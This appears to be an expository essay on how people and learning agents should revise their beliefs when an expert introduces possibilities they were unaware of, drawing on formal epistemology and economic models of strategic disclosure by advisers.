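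The expert then has to tell the learner about an action a′ that was better than the action a it took. Let s be the true state, and let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The expert knows that Q(s, a′) > Q(s, a). If she described s in full, she might have to name dozens of variables the learner is unaware of. If she mentioned only the variables it knows, her advice might be false, because a′ could be worse than a in another state that looks the same to the learner. So she says, in effect, that a′ would have been better than a in the last step. "The last step" refers to the true state without describing it, much as a physician can refer to "whatever oncologists now use".

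The learner concludes that a′ is a possible action and that it is better than a in at least one state that looks like the last one. Both conclusions will remain true whatever the learner discovers later. It also provisionally assumes that a′ is better than a in every state that looks like the last one, and acts on this even if its own data suggest otherwise.

The working assumption can be wrong even if the expert never makes a mistake. Suppose a pharmacologist tells a prescriber that drug B would have been better than drug A for a certain patient. She bases this on a gene he has never heard of. He starts giving drug B to everyone with the same symptoms, until she tells him that drug A would have been better for one of them. The two patients look alike to him, so her remarks seem to contradict each other. He can infer that the patients differ in some way he is unaware of, and ask her what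 it is. When she names the gene, he gives up the working assumption but keeps the other two conclusions.

The learner in the model asks this kind of question too. It also asks when two states that look the same bring different rewards, which shows that something it doesn't know about affects the reward. According to *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, the learner asks for the missing variable instead of guessing, because it might later have to retract a wrong guess. The expert's answer contains at most one new term. In a companion paper by Innes and Lascarides (2019), *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, the expert likewise recommends an improvement that introduces as few unfamiliar actions as possible.

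Innes and Lascarides prove a lemma about what this achieves when the best policy uses an action the learner is unaware of. In the long run, either the expert names an action that is new to the learner, or the learner's average shortfall settles at or below the level she tolerates. They prove a similar lemma for variables. The guarantee is about performance, so a learner who does well enough may remain unaware of useful actions forever.

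Innes and Lascarides tested the method on two standard problems. In Coffee Robot, a robot has to buy coffee and bring it to its owner, preferably without getting wet. The problem has 6 yes-or-no variables and 4 actions, and the learner started with one of each. Factory, in which the learner shapes, paints and joins parts, has 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action. The learner started with one variable and four actions. They averaged the results over 50 runs of 1,000 steps on Coffee Robot and 20 runs of 10,000 steps on Factory. The learner converged on the best policy in both problems. A version that discarded what it had learned after each discovery also converged on the best policy, but more slowly.

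They also varied the shortfall the expert would tolerate, from 0.01 to 0.5. In Coffee Robot, the most tolerant expert typically never mentioned that the robot could fetch an umbrella, but this made little difference to the learner's total reward. In Factory, where there was more to discover, the learner with the most tolerant expert earned substantially less. So an adviser who speaks only when things are going badly may be good enough for a simple problem, but can leave a client much worse off when the problem is complicated.

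The model assumes that the expert is honest and competent, so a novice can't use it to decide whom to trust. Without that assumption, contradictory advice could also mean that the adviser was wrong. A bluffer could cover up a mistake by inventing a gene that distinguishes the two patients. But if a laboratory can detect the gene, the prescriber can have both patients tested and then see whether the result predicts which drug works for later patients. Asking an adviser what distinguishes two cases that look the same can therefore help a novice check the adviser as well as learn from him.

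### When to follow advice without the reasons

Suppose the specialist has only five minutes and tells the patient to stay out of her workshop for two weeks, without explaining why. If his earlier warnings have usually proved correct and he has nothing to gain from her absence, it makes sense to do as he says. She loses a little income, she can go back to work afterwards, and she will see whether her cough improves. She should first tell him anything he may not have thought of, such as an order she has to finish that week.

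If he recommends removing part of a lung, his record should count for less, because she can't undo the operation and a good record with ordinary coughs may be little evidence that he is right about a rare disease. She should ask him to write down his reasons even if she couldn't follow them, because another surgeon could check them. In an emergency, she may have to rely on his record and credentials alone, since there may be no time for this and waiting could be worse than acting without an explanation.

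Following advice in the case it was meant for is also safer than turning it into a rule. If the specialist's tablets cure this cough, the patient has learned that they worked once, in circumstances she can't fully describe. Her next cough may feel the same but have a different cause, so she should ask again before taking the leftover tablets.

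## What should someone believe after an expert names a new possibility?

In Roussos's hurricane case, a weather app gives a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London, a possibility you hadn't considered. You therefore have no earlier credence in a hurricane for conditionalisation to update. If you had given rain and shine 0.5 each, copying the app's 0.3 would make your credences add up to 1.3, so you also need to know which of them to lower.

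Roussos takes his method from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who imagined someone looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Afterwards her credences are 0.7 that it is green, 0.25 that it is blue and 0.05 that it is violet, but she can't describe what she saw that led her to them. Jeffrey takes these three credences as given, without modelling the experience that produced them, and works out her other credences from them.

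An expert's report can play the same role. Suppose the app gives a 60% chance of rain, and you think your chance of being late for work is 0.5 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. Your credence that you will be late should become 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.34. This rule, called Jeffrey conditioning, assumes that the report gives you no reason to change the 0.5 or the 0.1.

You have no such conditional credences about hurricanes, so Roussos needs a longer procedure. Suppose you take a hurricane to be distinct from both rain and shine. The model then has four steps:

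1. **Grow the set of propositions.** You add "hurricane" and its combinations with what you already had, such as "rain or hurricane". You were certain of "rain or shine", but it could now be false.
2. **Extend the old credences.** You thought rain and shine equally likely, and you still do. If there is going to be one or the other, you give each 0.5. You don't yet have a credence in a hurricane.
3. **Impose the expert's number.** You give the hurricane 0.3.
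4. **Adjust the rest.** This leaves 0.7 for rain or shine, which you divide equally, so each gets 0.35.

If the app mentions only the hurricane, you still don't know whether your car is safe outside. This was one of Roussos's complaints about the standard account of deference, but his own model doesn't settle it either, and he regards this as a difficulty for any theory of awareness growth. If the app adds that a hurricane would damage 80% of parked cars, and you had put the risk to yours at 0.01, your new credence in damage should be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.25.

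### When the expert reports a conditional probability

Experts often say how likely one thing is if another is true. In Roussos's example, Eva has a family history of ovarian cancer, and her doctors have put her lifetime risk at 3–5%. She recently heard of a BRCA2 gene mutation, which about 1 in 1,000 people have. While she waits for her genetic test result, a doctor tells her that her risk is about 23% if she has the mutation and still 3–5% if she does not.

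Eva probably had no credence in getting cancer given the mutation, so she adopts the doctor's figures, taking 4% as the middle of the range. The doctor has said nothing about whether she has the mutation, so she leaves that credence at 0.001. Her overall credence in getting cancer is then

0.23 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.999 = 0.0402.

This is almost exactly what it was before, but she now knows what a positive result would mean. She used a rule called Adams conditioning, which replaces her credences in cancer given each test result and keeps her credence in the mutation.

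The second part of the rule is somewhat doubtful here, because the 1 in 1,000 figure is the mutation's frequency among people in general, and a family history of ovarian cancer makes the mutation more likely. If Eva's chance of having it were 1 in 10, her overall risk would be 0.023 + 0.036, or about 6%. She should therefore ask how common the mutation is in families like hers, and not treat the doctor's silence as a reason to keep her old estimate.

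### Which old beliefs should stay the same?

The second step of the hurricane case assumed that you would go on thinking rain and shine equally likely. Karni and Vierø proposed a general rule of this kind in 2013 and named it Reverse Bayesianism. If P stands for your credences before your awareness grows and P⁺ for your credences afterwards, then for any two possibilities A and B that you already had in mind,

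P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

Roussos uses a closely related rule by Bradley, called Rigid Extension. Let T be the proposition that one of your old possibilities is true, such as "rain or shine". Then for every old proposition X,

P⁺(X | T) = P(X).

In other words, if you set the new possibility aside, you should believe what you believed before. The two rules agree about rivals like rain and shine, and about the patient who gave bronchitis 0.6 and asthma 0.4. If the specialist tells her only that his credence in sarcoidosis is 0.4, she adopts that credence and divides the remaining 0.6 in the old ratio of three to two, which gives 0.36 to bronchitis and 0.24 to asthma.

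Mahtani shows that it can be unclear which ratio to keep. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You therefore give a credence of 0.5 each to heads, tails and "it will land with the lion face up". Then you become aware that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead. If Reverse Bayesianism applies to all your old credences, tails and lion must remain equally likely, so you have to give Stonehenge a credence of 0.

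The rule clearly gives the wrong answer even if we apply it only to heads and lion, neither of which can be true if Stonehenge lands face up. Suppose you give Stonehenge 0.2. Heads should stay at 0.5, and lion should fall to 0.3. But the rule gives heads and lion 0.4 each, so you would now think that a fair coin will probably land tails, just because two pictures might be on that side.

But the same restriction works well for Mahtani's guest who hears singing from the shower. Suppose she first gives the landlord and Bob a credence of 0.5 each, and then gives a possible second tenant 0.2. It seems right for her to lower the landlord and Bob to 0.4 each, because a second tenant makes it more likely that a tenant is singing. Her old credences had the same structure as yours about the coin. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on Reverse Bayesianism is likely to give the right answer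 in both cases.

Roussos replies in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that these cases combine two questions. The first is how your new possibilities correspond to your old ones, which he calls awareness revision. The second is what credences to give them, which he calls belief extension. Reverse Bayesianism answers only the second, and can be applied only after the first is answered. With the coin, you should match your old credence of 0.5 to "tails", and with the singer, the guest should match hers to "Bob". Keeping the old ratios then gives the right result in both cases.

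This makes the rule usable again, but most of the difficulty is now in the matching. Roussos proposes matching conservatively, by keeping whatever earlier reasoning the discovery hasn't undermined. You believed that heads and tails were equally likely because the coin was fair, and the news about Stonehenge doesn't affect that. The guest's reasoning depended on there being just one tenant, which she now doubts. He calls this a partial proposal, and a listener will often need some knowledge of the subject to see which parts of her reasoning still hold.

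The patient could also go wrong if she had thought of her two diseases as "the infectious one" and "the non-infectious one", with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. If she kept 0.4 for all non-infectious diseases together, the specialist's 0.4 for sarcoidosis would leave zero for asthma. She does better to treat her old 0.4 as her credence in asthma alone. An adviser can help by explaining whether the new possibility is a form of something she had already considered or an alternative to it.

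Mahtani instead thinks that people often have attitudes to possibilities that have never crossed their minds. A guest on her first visit to what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, whereas an old friend of both men, who has often stayed in their small flat, would be astonished. Neither had considered this possibility, so their different reactions suggest that the guest was already disposed to find it more likely than the friend was. This is plausible for tenants, but Mahtani doesn't claim that it works for radically new concepts. The patient had never heard of sarcoidosis, and it's hard to see how she could already have been disposed to find it likely or unlikely.

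### Can a new possibility change the old ratios?

Steele and Stefánsson object to conservative rules in general. In one of their examples, your partner says she will be working late, but that evening you see her go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you had not thought of. You now find it much more likely, relative to an affair, that your partner and your best friend are just good friends. The ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has changed, and you seem perfectly rational.

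The party can do this because it is compatible with their being good friends, and in fact suggests that they are. In the patient's case, we assumed that exactly one disease is the cause, so each possibility excludes the others. If her symptoms fit bronchitis somewhat better than asthma, they still do after she hears of a third disease. Steele and Stefánsson accept that Reverse Bayesianism may be defensible in restricted settings like this one.

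They also think that splitting old possibilities can change the ratio of your credences in them. Suppose you know that tonight's film is either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, both of which you speak badly. It then occurs to you that the language could be easy or difficult. You think the owner of the cinema is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You therefore become more confident that the film is a thriller. Rigid Extension forbids this, because it requires every old credence to stay the same when awareness grows by refinement.

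A defender could say that these examples contain two events: you become aware of something, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and you learn something, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing motivates this division, since the second event would be an odd, spontaneous piece of learning. That reply is fair for the film example, where you thought of the distinction without being told anything. It has less force when an expert reports a number, because the number is something further to learn. Roussos separates the two stages for this reason, though he doesn't suggest that the listener goes through them one after the other.

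It can also be hard to tell from someone's beliefs whether she has followed the rule. *Unforeseen Evidence* points out that by the time anyone can ask a newly aware person for her credences, she may have taken in new evidence too, which may have changed the ratios even though she follows Reverse Bayesianism. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) make the economists' version of the rule more flexible by allowing a discovery to rule out some states that a person had thought possible.

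### Do the usual arguments for Bayesian rules carry over?

Philosophers have several arguments that people should respond to evidence by conditionalisation. In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) tries to adapt six of them to awareness growth. Although the original arguments all support the same rule, the adapted versions support three different ones.

According to two of the arguments, your plan for responding to whatever you might learn should be the one with the highest expected value. One argument measures value by the results of your choices, and the other by features of the credences themselves, such as accuracy. To calculate a plan's expected value, you need credences in the different things you might learn. But you can't have credences in the specific ways your awareness might grow, because considering them would already make you aware of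 them. So these arguments don't constrain how you respond when your awareness grows. Pettigrew calls this result Anything Goes.

Two other arguments show that you are open to a guaranteed loss of money or accuracy unless your present credences are a weighted average of those you might adopt later. This requirement does apply to awareness growth, but it permits strange plans. Suppose your credence that your friend Jan is on the political left is 0.5. You could plan to raise it to 0.9 if you learn that there are two kinds of left-winger, provided you also plan to lower it to 0.1 if you learn that there are two kinds of right-winger. If we look only at how you changed your credence, and not at what you had planned, the requirement rules out nothing.

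The last two arguments use your old credences to choose your new ones directly. In a refinement, they imply that you should keep all your old credences. In an expansion, they imply nothing, because your old credences no longer cover all the possibilities, so you can't use them to calculate an expected value.

Pettigrew thinks that requiring you to keep your old credences is too strict even in a refinement. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and give 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, because you would have done so if you had known of them from the start. Your credence that she is a liberal would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2, which Reverse Bayesianism forbids.

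Pettigrew's explanation is that old credences should guide you only as long as you still see the world through them. Discovering a new possibility can make you step back and ask how you arrived at them. The answer will matter for some of your beliefs but not for most. For example, you would think the same about what you had for breakfast whether or not you had heard of a second kind of liberal. His test, roughly, is whether you would now have different credences if you had known of the possibility from the beginning. He offers this as a description of when people give up their old credences, and doesn't think any norm determines when they should.

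The test is still useful to the patient. If she gave bronchitis a credence of 0.6 because six in ten of her coughing workmates had it and the rest had asthma, learning that sarcoidosis is possible gives her little reason to change the ratio of bronchitis to asthma. She has much less reason to keep that ratio if she divided her credence between the diseases she could think of, with a small adjustment for bronchitis.

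She can't leave her credences entirely as they were, though, and Pettigrew describes a betting argument that shows why. At her old credences she would pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if she has bronchitis, and 40p for one that returns £1 if she has asthma. With both bets, she breaks even if she has either disease and loses £1 if she has sarcoidosis, so she could lose money but can't win any. She can see this once she is aware of sarcoidosis. The argument gives her a reason to lower her combined credence in bronchitis and asthma, but it doesn't determine by how much.

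### What the expert's testimony adds

Even if we accept Reverse Bayesianism, then, the new possibility has no credence yet. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, note that the rule does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they add a further assumption to narrow them down. An expert can fill the gap more directly. The patient's credences depend on how much the specialist tells her:

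| What the specialist says | Bronchitis | Asthma | Sarcoidosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| He only names sarcoidosis | 0.6 × (1 − s) | 0.4 × (1 − s) | s (not determined) |
| He gives sarcoidosis 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| He gives all three of his credences | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the expert gives his credence in all three diseases, the patient doesn't need her old ratio of bronchitis to asthma. He thinks bronchitis is twice as likely as asthma, while she thought it was only one and a half times as likely, and she has good reason to prefer his figure because he has seen her scan. Conservative rules therefore matter most when an expert says little. A patient who doubts how she arrived at her old credences can avoid relying on them by asking for the expert's credence in every disease, including those she had already thought of.

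When an expert introduces a new distinction, one number is often not enough to determine your new credences. Suppose you give rain and shine 0.5 each and have not thought about temperature, and a weather app reports a 60% chance that it will be warm. Roussos points out that this leaves open how warmth and rain are related. Your credence in warm rain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. If the app adds that warmth is equally likely in rain and shine, that credence must be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

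Some philosophers think that none of this requires new rules. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism with catch-all propositions. On this view, becoming aware of something always refines a possibility you already had. A patient who had given 0.25 to "something I have not thought of" could take her credence in sarcoidosis out of that 0.25. But if the specialist gives sarcoidosis 0.4 and she defers to him, 0.25 is not enough, so she also has to lower her credence in the familiar diseases, and her reason for doing so is his testimony.

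### Experts who are unreliable or who disagree

The model assumes an ideal expert, which can be defined as one who is calibrated. For example, about 30% of the things she gives a 30% chance turn out to be true. Roussos acknowledges that real experts fall short of this, but argues that it often still makes sense to treat them as calibrated, because their probabilities are better than a novice's guess and the novice doesn't know in which direction they err.

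Sometimes you know how accurate an expert's past forecasts were. If only one in ten of the storms to which the app gave a 30% chance had arrived, you could correct its figure to 0.1 before using it, and end up with credences of 0.45 in rain, 0.45 in shine and 0.1 in a hurricane. But you would have almost no record of its forecasts for hurricanes in London. The model itself also doesn't check whether the expert is reliable. If a bluffer told the patient that his credence in the invented disease "pulmonary velosis" was 0.4, the four steps would lead her to give it 0.4 too. She has to decide whether to trust him before she begins.

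Disagreement is a more serious problem. Suppose one app gives the hurricane 30% and another gives it 10%. If you defer to one and then the other, your credence will be whichever number you read last. Roussos can deal with compatible reports. If one expert says that a probability is above 50% and another that it is below 60%, you can adopt the range between them. When reports contradict each other, he accepts that you must combine deference with another method, such as averaging. An equal average of the two apps would give the hurricane 20% and leave 40% each for rain and shine, but you would need a reason to weight the apps equally.

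Experts who give different credences may not really disagree, so this should be checked before averaging. The technician had thought only of bronchitis and asthma, and gave them 0.9 and 0.1. The specialist gives sarcoidosis 0.4. The technician has no opinion about sarcoidosis, so the patient would misrepresent him if she counted his silence as a credence of zero and averaged the two to get 0.2. She could instead treat his numbers as applying only if she has one of his two diseases, in the spirit of Rigid Extension. She would then give 0.4 to sarcoidosis and divide the remaining 0.6 in his ratio, with 0.54 for bronchitis and 0.06 for asthma. This uses what each of them knows, provided that the specialist took the breathing test into account in arriving at 0.4.

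Deference can also go wrong because the listener has no exact equivalent for what the expert said. Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2025), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, give the example of two people discussing the price of oil. One thinks in steps of 10 dollars and the other in steps of 100 yuan, which they take to be worth 15 dollars. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between 75 and 105 dollars, which the first person can't express. Her closest ranges are 80 to 100 dollars, which is too narrow, and 70 to 110, which is too wide. If she defers to an expert who gives the yuan range a probability of 0.6, she should give the narrow range at most 0.6 and the wide one at least 0.6.

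Sometimes a person can't translate an expert's claim into her own terms without leaving out a possibility. In another of their cases, the expert is aware that oil prices can be negative, as they briefly were early in the Covid pandemic, and the other person is not. The expert's "below 200 yuan" then includes prices that she has no way to describe. If she hears it as "between 0 and 30 dollars", she will assign the expert's probability to the wrong proposition, possibly without either of them noticing.

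### A possibility without a number

The medical student who lives with the patient mentioned sarcoidosis but couldn't say how likely it was, so her new credence in it, s in the table above, could be anything. It probably shouldn't be zero if she takes him seriously. Francetich and Schipper impose a similar condition, which they call wariness. A buyer who becomes aware of new kinds of cost must give at least some of them a positive probability. Such a condition still allows a credence of one in a million in sarcoidosis.

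The number of diseases the student can name is no guide to how likely they are. If she knows nothing else about the three diseases, Pettigrew's reasoning about Jan allows treating them as equally likely, but the student could then change her beliefs just by naming more diseases. If he listed ten rare lung diseases from a textbook and she divided her credence equally among all twelve, her combined credence in bronchitis and asthma would fall from 1 to 1/6. An adviser with something to gain could take advantage of this.

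A rough comparison would help more than a longer list. Suppose the student remembers that sarcoidosis is less common than asthma among people with coughs like the patient's. Roussos allows experts to report such comparisons, though these usually give the listener only a range of probabilities. If the patient keeps her old ratio, the probability of sarcoidosis, s, must be less than that of asthma, 0.4 × (1 − s), so s must be below about 0.29. That may be enough for her to decide. If she would agree to have a tissue sample taken only when the probability of sarcoidosis was at least 0.3, she can decide against it for now. But the range doesn't settle the matter if she would agree at 0.05, so in that case she should ask someone who can give her a number.

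## What if the expert gains by leaving things unsaid?

The rules for revising credences apply only once an expert has named a new possibility, and an expert with interests of her own may prefer not to name it. Suppose a broker earns her largest commission on a fund that would lose heavily if a foreign currency fell. Her client has never thought about exchange rates, so he can't ask about them. If the currency falls, the broker can tell him that she hadn't thought of that risk either.

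*Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2024) treats the expert's ability to leave things unsaid as the critical feature of such cases. An expert can always pretend to be less aware than she is, because nobody can prove what she had in mind, but she can't pretend to be more aware, because she would have to describe something she can't. The second claim is less safe outside the model, where an expert can make something up, as the doctor did with "pulmonary velosis." Still, an invented investment is hard to deliver once a client has put it in a contract.

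An expert takes a bigger risk by withholding evidence that the client knows exists than by not mentioning a possibility the client has never considered. If a seller refuses to show the inspection report on a used car, the buyer will assume the report is bad, so sellers with good reports show them. The buyer can reason this way because she knows that inspection reports exist. A client who has never thought of exchange rates notices nothing odd when his broker doesn't mention them. If he suspects he is missing something, he can ask "Is there anything else I should know?", but the broker runs little risk by answering "no".

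Experts sometimes gain by speaking up. In Francetich and Schipper's model, a contractor can profit from telling a buyer about unexpectedly high costs, because his own costs then look better by comparison. But if the only costs the buyer hasn't thought of are lower than the ones she knows about, no contractor tells her about them. Contractors may therefore tell a homeowner a lot about what could go wrong with her new kitchen but nothing about a cheaper way to build it.

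### Hiding the options in the middle

An expert can also influence a client by choosing which options to mention. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a principal who delegates a choice to an agent who is aware of more options than she is. One of their applications is a manager who buys products for an organisation.

Imagine that the director of a clinic asks such a manager to buy a scanner. Scanners range from 0 (basic) to 1 (elaborate). The clinic's needs, θ, are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the manager will find out what they are. He would like to buy the scanner at θ. The director would prefer the one at θ − 0.2, because the money comes out of her budget. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the scanner he buys and the one he or she would have preferred. They then take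 three steps:

1. Before he learns θ, the manager tells the director about as many scanners as he likes.
2. The director writes a list of scanners he may buy. She can list only those she is aware of.
3. The manager learns θ and buys whichever scanner on the list suits him best.

A director who was aware of every scanner would permit everything up to 0.6. The manager would then buy the scanner at 0.6 whenever θ is above 0.6. In those cases θ averages 0.8, so the director's preferred scanner averages 0.6, the same as the one the manager buys.

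Now suppose that at first she has heard only of scanners up to 0.4. The manager does best to tell her about all the others except those between about 0.43 and 0.77. She then has to decide whether to permit the scanner at 0.77. If she does, he will buy it whenever θ is above 0.6, since it is then closer to what he wants than the one at 0.43. Her own preference in those cases still averages 0.6, and 0.43 and 0.77 are equally far from that. She is therefore indifferent, and Auster and Pavoni assume that she permits the higher one. (If she didn't, the manager could persuade her by hiding slightly less above 0.6 than below it.)

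| Scanners the director is aware of | What she permits | Manager's average loss | Director's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those up to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.072 | 0.040 |
| All except those between 0.43 and 0.77 | 0 to 0.43, and 0.77 | 0.007 | 0.036 |
| All | 0 to 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.029 |

The manager gains by hiding the moderate scanners because the director would have stopped at one of them. He loses some flexibility when θ is a little below 0.6, but this matters less to him than having a better scanner whenever θ is high. The director still does better than if he had told her nothing, but she misses most of the benefit of full disclosure.

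How much he hides depends on how far their preferences differ. If she preferred the scanner at θ − 0.1, he would leave out a range only half as wide. It also depends on which scanners she already knows about. Under conditions that this example meets, Auster and Pavoni prove that the agent reveals everything if and only if the principal is already aware of the option at which a fully aware principal would set the limit. Here that option is the scanner at 0.6. If the director had heard of it, he would gain nothing by hiding the others, however many she was unaware of. If she had instead heard of one at 0.55, he could hide only those between 0.55 and 0.65.

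A sensible director might notice the gap between 0.43 and 0.77 and ask whether anything lies between them. She could also permit "any scanner up to 0.6" without naming each one. Auster and Pavoni acknowledge that a principal who could describe every option, and was unsure only which ones were available, would want to fill the gap. Their result therefore fits cases where the options don't lie on a visible scale like price and the client has to know of a product before she can permit it.

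They also cite evidence from their earlier work on about 1,400 Italian retail investors. The less knowledgeable investors said that advisers had offered them fewer products, and they considered those products more extreme. The model predicts this, but the investors were reporting their own experience, and people who know little about finance may also remember fewer products or find ordinary ones extreme.

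The wording of the list matters too. If the director listed the scanners that the manager may *not* buy, the manager would have no reason to tell her about any others, because he could buy any that she hadn't thought of.

### Letting the expert come back with a proposal

The director could add a clause that lets the manager propose a new scanner after he has learned θ. Although she could refuse any proposal, the clause would give him a reason to tell her less at the start, because he could reveal each scanner when he needed it.

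With such a clause, the manager at first hides everything between 0.4 and 0.8, which is the most he can hide. The director permits the scanners up to 0.4 and the one at 0.8. Suppose θ turns out to be 0.5, and he proposes the scanner at 0.5. She infers that he prefers it to the ones at 0.4 and 0.8, which means θ is between 0.45 and 0.65. Over that range her average loss is 0.026 if she accepts and 0.041 if she refuses, so she accepts.

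A director who had every scanner in mind would realise that he would have proposed the one at 0.52 if θ had been 0.52, and conclude that θ was exactly 0.5. She would then prefer 0.3, so she would refuse and leave him with the scanner at 0.4. The actual director can't reason like this because she doesn't know what else he could have proposed. She sometimes accepts a proposal that she should refuse, but she gains from accepting others. If θ is 0.7, for example, he proposes the scanner at 0.7 instead of buying the one at 0.8, which is further from her own preference of 0.5.

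In the equilibrium that Auster and Pavoni study, the manager ends up free to buy anything up to 0.8, and the director's average loss is 0.035, slightly less than the 0.036 she would lose without the clause. But if she had started out knowing only of scanners up to 0.2, he could have hidden everything between 0.2 and 1 and ended up free to buy whatever he liked. Her average loss would then have been 0.040. In this example, the clause helps her only if she already knows of a scanner within about 0.24 of the limit of 0.6. It therefore hurts the clients who know least, even though they might seem to have the most reason to leave a contract open.

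### Why a less aware client may allow more

*Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) considers an investor who, unlike the director, knows all the options but has not thought of everything that might happen in the economy. Lei and Zhao number the possible states of the economy from 0 to 1, with higher numbers being riskier, and investments by how defensive they are. The expert wants to match the investment to the state, while the investor prefers one slightly more defensive, say 0.1 higher. The investor decides which investments the expert may use, and the expert then observes the state and picks one.

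A fully aware investor would bar the most aggressive investments, those below 0.2. Suppose another investor has thought only of state 0.5 and regards it as certain. She wants the investment at 0.6, so she bars only those between 0.4 and 0.6. The expert then finds 0.4 and 0.6 equally good in state 0.5, and she counts on him to pick 0.6. She allows everything below 0.4 because she sees no reason he would choose it. But if the state turns out to be 0.1, he will choose the investment at 0.1. Both investors would want 0.2 in that state, and the fully aware investor's rule would have led him to choose it.

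| States the investor has thought of | What she bars | Expert's average squared distance from his preference | Investor's average squared distance from hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.0007 | 0.0107 |
| All from 0 to 1 | Everything below 0.2 | 0.0027 | 0.0087 |

The expert does better with the unaware investor, so he tells her nothing. If she were somewhat more aware and had thought of every state from 0.4 to 0.7, she would bar the investments between 0.2 and 0.6, many of which he would often want to use. He would then tell her about all the remaining states, so that she would instead bar the investments below 0.2, which he needs less often. Lei and Zhao connect this with empirical studies in which people with more financial knowledge receive better advice.

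Lei and Zhao point out that their result depends heavily on the assumption that the investor permits an investment when she is indifferent about whether to permit it. A more suspicious investor who had thought only of state 0.5 would bar everything below 0.6, including the investments she saw no use for. The expert would then want to tell her about the safer states, since otherwise he could never use an aggressive investment. So a client can learn more from an expert by refusing whatever she sees no reason for until he supplies one. The same lesson applies to the director's choice between listing what the manager may buy and listing what he may not.

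Lei and Zhao suggest that governments may need to make disclosure mandatory. This works for risks that the regulator has thought of and can put on a standard form. It works less well for risks that only the expert has thought of, because he can claim that he was unaware of them too, although internal emails might sometimes prove otherwise.

### A contract that changes only if the expert agrees

Piermont's approach is to make disclosure worth the expert's while. In his example, an investor can put his money into one of three assets, α, β and γ. The exchange rate will be either good or bad for him, with equal probability. His payoffs depend on it, whereas the broker's depend only on the asset, perhaps because some pay her a higher commission:

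| Asset | Investor, good rate | Investor, bad rate | Investor, average | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| β | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| γ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The investor has never thought about exchange rates, so he can't write a contract that depends on them. Piermont assumes the investor does know the average payoff of each asset. He picks β, which gives him 3 and the broker 2.

If the broker told the investor about exchange rates, he could do better by choosing α if the rate is good and β if it is bad, for an average of (4 + 6)/2 = 5. But the broker would then receive (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which is less than the 2 she gets by saying nothing, so she keeps quiet. Her silence is wasteful because another contract would make both of them better off. With γ if the rate is good and β if it is bad, the investor would get (2 + 6)/2 = 4 and the broker would get (4 + 2)/2 = 3.

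They can reach that contract if the investor first commits to β and promises to replace it only with the broker's consent. After she tells him about exchange rates, he looks for the contract that is best for him among those that give her at least 2. The combination of γ and β is the best of these, and since it raises her payoff from 2 to 3, she has a reason to speak. (The 2024 draft prints a different solution, with α if the rate is good and γ if it is bad. By the draft's own payoffs, that would give the investor only 2, which is less than he gets from β alone.)

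Piermont calls the general procedure an iterated revelation mechanism. It works like this:

1. The client commits to a contract that he can already describe.
2. The expert reveals something new or stops. If she stops, the current contract takes effect.
3. The client proposes a new contract, which can make use of what she has revealed.
4. If she accepts, the new contract replaces the old one and they return to step 2. If she refuses, the old contract takes effect.

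The client never has to describe something he is unaware of. The procedure also helps a client like the one in Piermont's earlier work, who would not commit to any plan for buying a phone because he suspected that a better one might turn up. He can commit to a plan now and still improve it later, as long as the other party agrees.

### Why one round is not enough

Piermont's second example is the same except that the investor is also unaware of asset β. He therefore starts with α, which gives him 2 and the broker 0.

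If the broker reveals everything at once, her client will choose α if the exchange rate is good and β if it is bad. This raises her payoff from 0 to 1. But if she mentions only β, he switches to β whatever the exchange rate, and she gets 2. If she had only one chance to speak, she would therefore mention only β, and he would never hear about exchange rates.

With a second round, she has a reason to go on. The contract for β is now the one she can insist on, so they are back in the first example, and telling him about exchange rates raises her payoff from 2 to 3:

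| What the broker reveals | Investor | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| Everything at once | 5 | 1 |
| Only asset β | 3 | 2 |
| Asset β first, then exchange rates | 4 | 3 |

The investor ends up fully aware, but he gets 4 instead of the 5 he would have had if she had told him everything at once. *Eliciting Awareness* (Piermont 2023), an earlier version of the paper, uses the term "awareness rent" for what the expert gains by controlling what he becomes aware of and when. An expert who brings up one new point at each meeting may therefore be trying to improve her own terms, though she may also think her client can't take in everything at once.

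### When does the commitment work?

Piermont proves that any scheme that relies on voluntary disclosure and leads every possible expert to reveal everything has the same outcomes as some iterated revelation mechanism. An expert can always act as if she were less aware, so she will reveal everything only if she never does worse by revealing more. The client can't describe in advance what she might disclose, so he can't list what he would offer for each disclosure. But he can promise that whatever she tells him, she will keep at least what the current contract gives her. Without a credible promise, he can't be sure of full disclosure, though he might still get it from an expert who happens to want what he wants.

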